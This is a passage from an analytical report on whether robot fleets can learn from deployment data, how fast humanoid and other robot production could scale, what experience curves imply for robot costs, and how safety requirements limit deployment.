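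There is little evidence that the robot sped up during the deployment. In November 2024, before the main deployment, Figure claimed up to 1,000 placements a day, and its chief executive, Brett Adcock, predicted that more robots and data would improve on this (BimmerLife's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 flexes upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg*, 2024). The later totals average 720 parts per ten-hour shift, but this doesn't show that the robot slowed down, because the earlier figure was a peak. Inspenet's *Figure 02 robot transforms production at BMW plant* reports a 400% rise in productivity, but it gives the same figure of 1,000 placements, so the rise may predate the main deployment.

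Most of what Figure says it reused is knowledge about hardware. The forearm broke down more than any other part, so for the next model, Figure 03, engineers removed a circuit board and some moving cables and connected the wrist motors directly to the main computer. One robot's worth of work revealed this weakness, but finding rarer faults takes a larger fleet. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would probably not have appeared at BMW, whereas 1,000 robots on the same shifts would run into it about once a day. More robots can therefore make a design more reliable even if their recordings never train a model.

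Figure 03 has since started a different job at the plant, picking unsorted parts from containers and placing them in order on a trolley. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* credits the company's newer Helix 02 model and doesn't claim that recordings from the welding line helped train it. The robot also has new hands, with touch sensors and cameras in the palms. Because the hardware, the model and the task all changed at once, success at the new job wouldn't show how much was learned from the first deployment.

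### Why a million robots did not learn to handle things

The table compares the five cases. Only the gains for Robin and the stowing robot come from controlled tests, and Amazon ran those tests on its own systems.

| | Size of fleet | Work logged | Used for training | Improvement | Moved to a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFleet | Hundreds of thousands of robots | Up to 5 million hours for every five hours of work by a million robots | 0.7 to 5 million robot-hours per model | 10% more efficient travel (company claim) | New floors, but still routing |
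| Robin | Hundreds of stations | 2 billion packages | 395,000 picks | 19% fewer failed picks | No test reported |
| Stowing robot | One warehouse | 500,000 stows, or about 2,200 hours | No share given | 6% more items an hour | No test reported |
| Ambi | Equivalent to 25 robots at 2,000 hours a year | 250,000 hours | About 1% of data by January 2025 | No before-and-after figure | Stacking, with help from simulation (company claim) |
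| Figure at BMW | Equivalent to one robot | 1,250 hours | No share given | No before-and-after figure | New job, with a new robot and model |

Amazon's million robots could log Goldberg's 876 million hours in about five weeks. But most of their hours come from machines that drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it along a marked grid, often in areas closed to people.

Amazon also constrains its robots' work, as Paxton would expect. A marked floor makes driving easier, and a gripper with its own conveyor belt doesn't need skilled fingers. Goldberg's plan depends on narrow robots gradually moving to harder work, but a company can often make more money by simplifying the work instead.

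Even the arms mostly learned which action to choose, while engineers designed the movements. Robin's model ranks possible picks, and the stowing model selects which item should go where. Handling two billion packages could therefore improve Robin's choice of where to place its suction cups without producing a policy that another robot could use to turn a screw.

Handling a wide range of objects doesn't by itself teach a robot a wide range of tasks. Amazon claims that its Sparrow arm can handle over 200 million different products, far more than any laboratory could test. But moving a book between containers is much the same action as moving a bottle, so Sparrow could learn a lot about objects and very little about assembling or repairing them.

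None of these Amazon systems was an attempt to train a general policy, so their record is stronger evidence against relying on robot counts than against the deployment-data flywheel. Hudson and colleagues see their hand-designed behaviours partly as a way to generate data for learned ones, which is close to what Goldberg proposes. Li and colleagues expect larger vision models to benefit more from Robin's recordings.

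Data on handling objects should at least become less scarce. Amazon expects to more than double its robot arms in 2026, according to Infobae. If the new arms all do existing jobs, the company will mostly get more of the same kinds of recordings, and it already has more of those than it can use. Its robots would probably gain more abilities if even a few of the new arms did unfamiliar jobs and had sensors that record force as well as images.

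## How fast robots could be manufactured

Amazon took twelve years to go from 1,000 robots to a million. If robots could do most manual work, buyers would want far more than a million, and factories would take time to catch up. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They start with robot production in 2025.

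| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

The six-month doubling for humanoids is a poor guide to the future. If it held until 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, and demand for those uses may not grow like demand for labour. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, because companies already use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

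### What manufacturers made in 2026

The humanoid trend has held so far. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which is a doubling about every six months (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, also nearly a fourfold increase (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*).

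Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a claim of over 40,000. Some of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as a humanoid, such as whether a two-armed robot on wheels qualifies. Comparing the lowest count for one year with the highest for the next would show a doubling that didn't happen.

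Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030. At that rate, shipments would double every 16 months, much more slowly than they do now.

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, make most of the world's humanoids. Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports that AgiBot shipped 5,100 in 2025 and Unitree 4,200, with UBTech third at 1,000. In the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count, AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000, while UBTech fell to fourth. AgiBot's cumulative output reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The Chinese carmaker XPeng has also commissioned an automated humanoid line and plans mass production by the end of 2026, according to *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production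 as Tesla Optimus stalls* (Lambert, 2026).

American companies are further behind, and their targets have been a poor guide to their output. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. It shipped no more than 500 in 2025, and its high-volume line in California didn't start until October 2026. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla hasn't disclosed how many robots the line has made. Elon Musk now wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

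Figure went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It had made about 350 by late April 2026 and announced its 1,000th on 23 July, according to AlgeriaTech, so it averaged seven or eight a day in between. Making one robot an hour for a single daily shift, rather than around the clock, would explain why the average was well below 24 a day. More than 80% of its robots passed their final tests the first time.

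1X has a factory with capacity for 10,000 NEO humanoids a year and plans to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027 (1X, 2026). Customers ordered over 10,000 in the first five days, but the first robots went to the company's own laboratory and test homes. Another American maker, Agility, has an order for 1,000 robots to ship in 2027. It sold none in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

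### What happened when demand jumped

Denain and Rivière first use sudden surges in demand for other complicated goods to estimate how quickly robot output could grow. Each multiplier in the table is one year's output divided by the previous year's.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
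| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude that a surge in demand raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range excludes both rubber, an industry the US built from almost nothing, and drones, where growth barely accelerated by this measure. Drones are still informative because output passed 2 million a year even though production began in small workshops.

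If output doubles every $T$ months and the surge raises the multiplier by a factor of $s$, the new doubling time is

$$T'=\frac{12\ln 2}{\ln\left(s\cdot 2^{12/T}\right)}$$

Output of quadruped robots now grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold growth, or a doubling every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives a doubling every five months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for established types of robot. Output of robotic arms could double more slowly, since the same formula gives about 20 months at the low end.

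Denain and Rivière expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, and they assume the doubling time for humanoids will have lengthened to nine months by then. If the surge comes at that point, three years of accelerated growth would bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

The method assumes that a surge multiplies existing growth, which favours products that were already growing fast. Governments at war can also order car factories to make tanks. On the other hand, a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, and wartime production collapsed as soon as the orders stopped.

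### Factories

Denain and Rivière's other method is to count what manufacturers would need. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think that with unlimited money, a robot factory in China would take six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory would take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant would take six to ten months. Tesla's Optimus line fits the estimate for conversions. The last cars left its part of the factory in early May, and robot production began in October. But output was still at an early stage, so the full conversion will take longer.

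The floor area they need is harder to estimate. Agility's factory covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the figure for cars. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{0.09}\approx 110\text{ million square feet}$$

That is roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

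Agility's factory makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so even the reduced density is more than ten times what the factory has achieved. 1X claims a capacity of 0.17 robots per square foot, also a target, while making many of its own parts. That density would cut the area needed to about 58 million square feet.

Construction delays the first wave of new robots, but it doesn't limit how many factories companies can build at once. If China built all 20 factories at the same time, they could open within a year, provided there were enough parts for the robots.

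### Precision parts

Other industries already buy so many cameras, batteries and bearings that buying more for robots would hardly affect the supply. Reducers, the sets of gears between a motor and a joint, are scarcer. They trade speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The basic humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry heavy loads. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids.

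| Part | Humanoids a year that present supply would allow | Growth in supply needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
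| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2-fold |

These limits assume that humanoid makers could buy the entire world supply, so the real limits are lower. Quadrupeds also need planetary reducers, about four each. If output reached 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year by the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière project, they would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year. That is slightly more than the world makes now, so suppliers would have to expand even without a surge in demand.

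More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot's 44 extra reducers were all strain wave reducers, the supply would cover about 210,000 robots a year instead of a million. Warehouse robots may not need such hands, though.

Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

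Many of the suppliers are in China, close to the robot makers, which helps them improve their parts quickly. American companies may benefit less. In late July 2026, the US banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*.

### Output by the end of 2030

The table shows what Denain and Rivière think yearly output could reach by the end of 2030 if demand surged three years earlier.

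| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, possibly 20 million | No figure given |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from past surges, mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts, which would leave only about two years of growth at full speed.

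### From yearly output to robots at work

Output figures count the robots made in a year, whereas the robot doubling time depends on how many are working. Let $P$ be current yearly output, $T$ its doubling time in years, $L$ how many years a robot lasts, and $u$ the share of surviving robots in use. If output has been growing steadily, the number at work is

$$W=u\,\frac{PT}{\ln 2}\left(1-2^{-L/T}\right)$$

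Suppose output doubles every six months until it reaches 7.5 million humanoids a year, the middle of the plausible range. Factories would by then have made about 5.4 million in total. Most of these robots would be new, so even if each lasted only three years, fewer than 2% would have worn out. If output doubled every three years instead, half of all the robots ever made would have worn out, with the same lifespan.

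Idle robots currently make a much bigger difference. According to Nexithon Technologies, Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working. If 3,000 are working, $u$ is 0.15, and a fleet of 5.4 million would have about 800,000 robots at work. Smart Analytics Global classifies over 70% of shipments in early 2026 as industrial or commercial, but a company can buy a robot without getting much work out of it. The share in use should rise if robots become more capable, since a surge in demand would presumably come from people who want them to work.

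Robots can also produce data before they do paid work. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla doesn't expect to deliver any of the robots to outside companies until the end of 2027. Figure also uses many of its robots for research and data collection.

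### Why Binder expects more robots

Binder expects the number of robots to go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years of AGI, and his model of the transition has about 20 million after four years. Denain and Rivière's estimate covers only three years. If the annual production rate then doubled from 7.5 million to 15 million over the fourth year, factories would make another 11 million humanoids that year, bringing the total to about 16 million. Starting from the middle of the "clearly achievable" range instead would give a four-year total of five or six million.

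So the two estimates are closer than they first appear, at least if suppliers expand quickly. Binder also counts more kinds of machine, including robotic arms and self-driving excavators. If output of robotic arms doubled every 10 to 16 months from its present level, factories would make another four to eight million in three years.

The main differences are in the assumptions. Denain and Rivière assume that people continue to design, manage and staff the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all this work. His transition model groups the economy into 71 industries and includes reducers in a much larger category of machinery, so it can't show a shortage of a single part.

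Replacing factory workers with robots probably wouldn't speed up production much in the first few years. Building and running enough factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take at most 160,000 people, plus more to make the parts. At a billion robots a year, the same ratio gives 16 million people, and robot labour would matter a great deal. Before then, AI and robots could help more by designing parts that are easier to make, setting up production lines faster and keeping them running at night. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026) reports that 1X hopes NEO robots will eventually build more NEOs, but doesn't use them for this yet.

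Some writers expect much faster growth. A commenter in the discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligent AI. The commenter argues that how much bottlenecks slow production depends on who manages them, since SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. That is a reason to expect superintelligent AI to beat historical growth rates. But to grow from 200,000 robots a year to a billion in that time, production would have to double more than 12 times, or about once a month, and even the fastest robot factory in Denain and Rivière's estimate would take six months to build.

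## What experience curves predict, and what they leave out

As manufacturers make more robots, each robot should get cheaper, and cheaper robots could let the fleet grow faster still. An experience curve plots a product's unit cost against the total number ever made. According to Wright's law, cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time that total doubles. If the first unit costs $C_1$, the $n$th costs

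$$C(n)=C_1\,n^{-b}$$

Doubling cumulative production, $n$, multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. The fraction saved, $1-2^{-b}$, is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, $b$ is about 0.32. A robot that costs $100,000 now would cost $80,000 after one doubling and $64,000 after two, and its cost would halve after about 3.1 doublings.

Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936, after finding that each aircraft needed less labour, material and overhead as cumulative production rose. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied only the manufacture of a fixed design. Workers got more practice and better tools while making the same aeroplane.

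In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow built learning by doing into a theory of economic growth. He argued that people learn by solving the problems that come up in production, and that they soon learn little from repeating the same problem. He measured experience by total investment in new machines, because each new machine puts workers in a new situation.

Engineers even apply Wright's law to products that nobody sells yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, uses it for the magnets and lasers in future fusion plants.

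### How well the law forecasts costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each year in the records, they fitted the formulas to earlier data only and compared the forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year however much companies produce.

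A formula based only on yearly output did worse over short periods, which suggests that experience matters in addition to the savings from running a large factory. The most complex formula, which combined experience with time, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Forecasts of this kind are still imprecise. One forecast using the Moore's law formula put the cost of home solar electricity in 2030 at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law has only a slight advantage over Moore's law. It also finds that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

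### Why the curve doesn't prove that production lowers costs

The two laws perform alike because output usually grows exponentially. The researcher Devendra Sahal worked out what follows from this. Suppose cost falls at a rate $m$ for reasons unrelated to production, while cumulative production grows at a rate $g$:

$$C=C_0e^{-mt},\qquad n=n_0e^{gt}$$

Eliminating time gives

$$C=C_0\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-m/g}$$

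This is Wright's law with $b=m/g$, even though production had no effect on cost. In Nagy and colleagues' data, the measured values of $b$ clustered tightly around $m/g$.

How much a robot boom would lower costs depends on why costs are falling. Suppose robots get 20% cheaper every year while cumulative production doubles every year. If increased production causes the savings, doubling it every six months instead would cut costs by 36% a year, making robots 74% cheaper after three years. If the savings come from better batteries and chips developed for other products, costs would keep falling by 20% a year, and robots would be only 49% cheaper after three years.

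Causation can also run the other way, because lower prices attract more buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Let $b$ be the true effect of experience, $a$ the rate at which costs fall for outside reasons, $d$ the rate at which demand grows for outside reasons, and $\epsilon$ the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Someone who simply plots cost against cumulative production will measure

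$$\hat b=\frac{a+bd}{a\epsilon+d}$$

If $a$ is 0.05 a year, $b$ is 0.1, $d$ is 0.1 a year and $\epsilon$ is 1, the measured value of $b$ is 0.4. The measured learning rate would then be 24%, although the true one is 7%.

Cumulative production may also reflect how hard companies work to improve a technology. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that high output could indicate how profitable the technology might be, which would motivate that work.

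### What wartime factories learned

Production data from the Second World War help separate these causes. Battlefield needs determined most of the demand for weapons, so low prices can't explain much of the rise in output. Production also rose and fell too abruptly to follow a smooth trend. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

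Lafond and colleagues used three sets of US records to estimate how much of the fall in cost came from experience with each product and how much from a general trend over time. The table converts their estimates into learning rates.

| Records | Learning rate if experience is the only cause | Learning rate after allowing for the trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
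| Unit cost of more than 500 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the military | 12% | 7% | 54% |

A simpler analysis of the labour records gives 20%, the same as Wright's classic figure. The estimate of 7% for contract prices is too imprecise to rule out zero.

This is good evidence that making more of a product lowers its cost, but by less than a plain experience curve implies. The effect of a product's own output can't be separated exactly from the trend shared by many products, since that trend could include know-how that spread from one wartime factory to another. Cost changes also varied widely between products, and a few became more expensive to make.

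A factory can appear to learn faster than it did if it buys better equipment or lowers its standards. Sixteen US shipyards delivered 2,699 Liberty cargo ships in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*), and the programme became a standard example of learning by doing. In an earlier draft, Thompson (1997) examined records from one of the largest yards and attributed almost all the gain in output per worker to more equipment per worker, new production methods, fuller use of the yard, and lower-quality ships, which were more likely to develop dangerous fractures. In the published paper, Thompson (2001) concludes more cautiously that estimates of learning change once they account for equipment, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality.

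A robot factory could produce the same illusion by automating its assembly line or letting more faulty wrists through inspection.

### What an aircraft factory forgot

Companies can also lose experience. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses labour records for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The first 112 followed a learning curve with a 30% rate, and the 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours per plane then rose again.

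Yearly output had swung between 4 and 42 planes, and Lockheed had laid off workers and retrained others for new positions. Benkard fitted a model in which the company loses 4% of its experience every month, so only 61% survives a year:

$$E_t=0.96\,E_{t-1}+q_{t-1}$$

Here $E_t$ is the experience that remains in month $t$, and $q_{t-1}$ is the previous month's output. The model explains both the fall in labour hours and the later rise. But forgetting may be much weaker elsewhere. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) gives new estimates for the Liberty shipyards, which show far less forgetting than earlier studies found, and possibly none.

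Forgetting matters most to a company whose sales stall. At constant output, experience in Benkard's model levels off at 25 months' worth of production. If monthly output doubles every year, experience also doubles every year, though it stays lower than it would be without forgetting. Lockheed also lost skills when workers left, whereas a fleet of robots that share a policy would keep its skills when individual robots were removed.

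Manufacturers also lose some of the benefit of experience when they change a design. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978, and Benkard estimates that only about 70% of production tasks carried over, even though workers built both versions in the same plants. Humanoid makers currently redesign their robots often, so an experience curve that counts all humanoids as one product probably overstates what these companies have learned.

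### Prices of arms, quadrupeds and humanoids

The evidence on robots themselves is thin. Davidson and Hadshar cite one estimate, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which implies that costs halve with every doubling of production. ARK doesn't provide the raw data. Output of industrial robot arms doubles only about every eight years, so even if the estimate holds for them, they would get roughly 8% cheaper a year.

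Unitree's prospectus provides better figures for quadrupeds. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* reports that the cost per robot fell from 22,300 yuan ($3,200) in 2022 to 12,100 yuan ($1,700) in the first three quarters of 2025. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that the company sold 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022 and about 30,000 in total from the start of 2022 to September 2025. If it sold almost none before 2022, cumulative sales doubled 3.6 times, and the learning rate was about 15%. If it sold 5,000 before 2022, the rate was about 24%.

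The average cost would also have fallen if customers had bought more of the smaller models. The same two figures fit a steady fall of about 19% a year, whatever the volume, so they can't show which law is right.

Prices can understate how much costs have fallen. Unitree's gross margin rose from 44% in 2022 to 60% in 2025. If quadrupeds earned that 60%, their average price fell by 22%, from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to about 30,000 in 2025, while their cost fell by 46%. A manufacturer can use the savings to build new factories even if it passes little of them on to customers, but it attracts new customers by lowering prices.

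The falling average price of humanoids reflects both cheaper manufacturing and a change in the products sold. Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s, for nearly 600,000 yuan ($86,000) each. A year later, it introduced the medium-sized G1, which accounted for much of the drop in average price. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, ten doublings from the first five. Wright's law with a 20% learning rate would predict an 89% fall in cost over those ten doublings, but only for robots of the same design.

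Davidson and Hadshar cite a broader estimate from Goldman Sachs that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year. The bank had earlier forecast 15% to 20%. If the 40% applies to humanoids, and cumulative production doubles every six months, costs are falling by about 23% per doubling. That is close to Wright's figure, though better parts from other industries could account for much of the fall.

### How far growth could accelerate

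If robots cost half as much to make, the same resources can build twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar infer that the fleet's growth rate would double each time the cost halves. They lack a trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they collect figures from other sectors. The last column of the table gives these figures as learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
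|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips measure experience by cumulative research spending, not by units produced. Using them for robots assumes that research spending will grow as fast as the fleet.

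Take three doublings as a middle value, and suppose the first doubling takes a year, about as long as Davidson and Hadshar expect once AI can control robots well. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

$$3\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots\right)=6\text{ years}$$

The sum covers infinitely many doublings, so something must stop the process before year six. Most of the growth comes near the end. The fleet is 8 times its original size after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter.

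If the growth rate doubles after every $k$ doublings, the total is $2k$ years, which is two to ten years across Davidson and Hadshar's range. The wartime estimates suggest a slower process. After allowing for the time trend, halving the cost took about 5 doublings in the labour records, 9 in the contract prices and 18 in the product costs. At those rates, the six years would become roughly 9, 19 or 36. Costs would also fall for outside reasons, but by less per doubling as doublings get shorter. But these experience curves all reflect human learning, and AI engineers might learn more from each robot.

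### The limits that come first

Energy would limit growth only once the fleet was very large. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power $10^{14}$ humanoids at 100 watts each. Growing from 100,000 robots to that number would take about 30 doublings, and by then the formula gives a doubling time of nine hours.

Precision parts such as planetary reducers would run short much sooner, after only a few doublings, and suppliers need time to expand.

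The cost of other equipment is a more serious problem. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, making robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time by little more than a month. Most of the capital is in buildings, machine tools, power stations and mines, and these would also have to get cheaper for growth to accelerate much. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment whose cost falls more slowly with experience could hold growth back.

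Old industries also take longer to double their cumulative production. Suppose steelmakers have already produced 30 times their current yearly output. If output now doubled every year, they would produce 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 times today's yearly output over the next four years, so their cumulative production would take four years to double once. A new product with almost no history could double its total several times in that period.

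Construction takes time however cheap the robots become. Let $r$ be the growth rate if factories opened instantly, and $L$ the time it takes to build one. The factories open today match the size of a fleet $L$ years ago, so the actual growth rate $g$ satisfies

$$g=r\,e^{-gL}$$

The table uses a construction time of six months, the shortest Denain and Rivière consider possible for a new robot factory in China. Both columns start with a doubling time of one year.

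| Cost of a robot | Doubling time if only cost matters | Doubling time with six-month construction |
|---|---|---|
| Today's cost | 12 months | 12 months |
| One half | 6 months | 7 months |
| One eighth | 6 weeks | 3.5 months |
| One thousandth | 9 hours | 27 days |

With this delay, 30 doublings would take about nine and a half years instead of six, even if everything else went perfectly. The delay slows the first few doublings only modestly, but it rules out the very fast ones unless builders can put up factories in weeks. Robots working through the night could shorten the six-month construction time.

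### Cheaper robots are different from better ones

An experience curve tracks the cost of making a robot, but a deployment-data flywheel depends on robots becoming able to do more. A factory can become much more efficient without changing what its product can do. For example, makers of robot vacuum cleaners have far more manufacturing experience than any humanoid company, but their machines still mostly clean floors.

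The two kinds of learning are easy to confuse because their rates are similar. In the middle of the plausible range for robot skill, doubling the data cuts failures by 19%, while Wright's classic learning rate cuts costs by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. But lower costs and fewer failures affect buyers differently. Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour to run and fails at three of the 60 tasks it attempts each hour. If each failure wastes 50 cents of labour, the customer pays $6.50 an hour in total, and halving the robot's cost brings this down to $4. If each failure ruins a $20 part, the total is $65, and halving the robot's cost only brings it down to $62.50, so this customer needs a more reliable robot.

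An improved product can cost more, so cost data can even make progress look like decline. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* mentions that Ford's later cars performed better and cost more. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of Indian companies in which research-heavy industries tended to have negative learning rates, perhaps because they were improving their products. A humanoid with touch sensors in its fingertips might similarly look like a step backwards on an experience curve if the sensors raised its cost.

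Manufacturing offers a partial precedent for sharing skill. Chicago Booth's *Manufacturing Influence* describes Levitt, List and Syverson's study of a car plant where defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks. A second shift then started, after its workers had watched the first for a week, and never had the early period of high defects. The new workers benefited from what others had learned, much as a new robot would benefit from an updated policy.

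The first shift's defect rate fell by only another 10% over the rest of the study. This fits Arrow's view that repeating the same problem teaches less and less, and is close to Paxton's argument about robots with narrow jobs.

The evidence that experience carries over to different work is weaker. Benkard treats the 70% overlap between two versions of one airliner as an upper limit on what would carry over to a different aircraft. Folding towels and assembling gearboxes probably have less in common than two airliners do, although a general robot policy may be able to use similarities that a production line can't. Lafond and colleagues cite research showing that technologies can improve substantially before anyone sells them, which is a better precedent for companies that train robots before deployment than for a feedback loop that depends on sales.

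Cheaper robots would still help developers collect data. At $20,000 each, 1,000 two-armed stations for exploring new tasks would cost $20 million, so halving the price would save $10 million. But if each station needs one person for 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour, wages would come to $40 million a year. Most of the cost would remain until the robots could reset their own scenes and judge their own attempts, which again depends on how skilled they are.

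## Safety approval, liability and demand for unproven robots

Safety barriers can make a robot too expensive to use, even if it is cheap to make. Agility Robotics had to keep earlier versions of its humanoid, Digit, behind physical barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, gave the example of a warehouse with 150 robots, each inside plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 feet. Together, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. In September 2026, Agility announced Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers.

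Safety rules, the risk of lawsuits and cautious buyers can all keep robots out of a workplace. This slows the deployment-data flywheel at its second link, because robots can't collect data in workplaces that don't use them.

### Why an emergency stop may not make a walking robot safe

Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe because it stands on a fixed base, but a walking robot needs its motors to keep its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a humanoid without power may fall, and that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. MIT Technology Review reports that a study group at the engineering association IEEE identified physical stability as the main safety problem for humanoids.

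Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms. If it toppled like a stiff, uniform pole of length $L$, the top would hit the floor at

$$v=\sqrt{3gL}=\sqrt{3\times 9.8\times 1.81}\approx 7.3\text{ metres per second}$$

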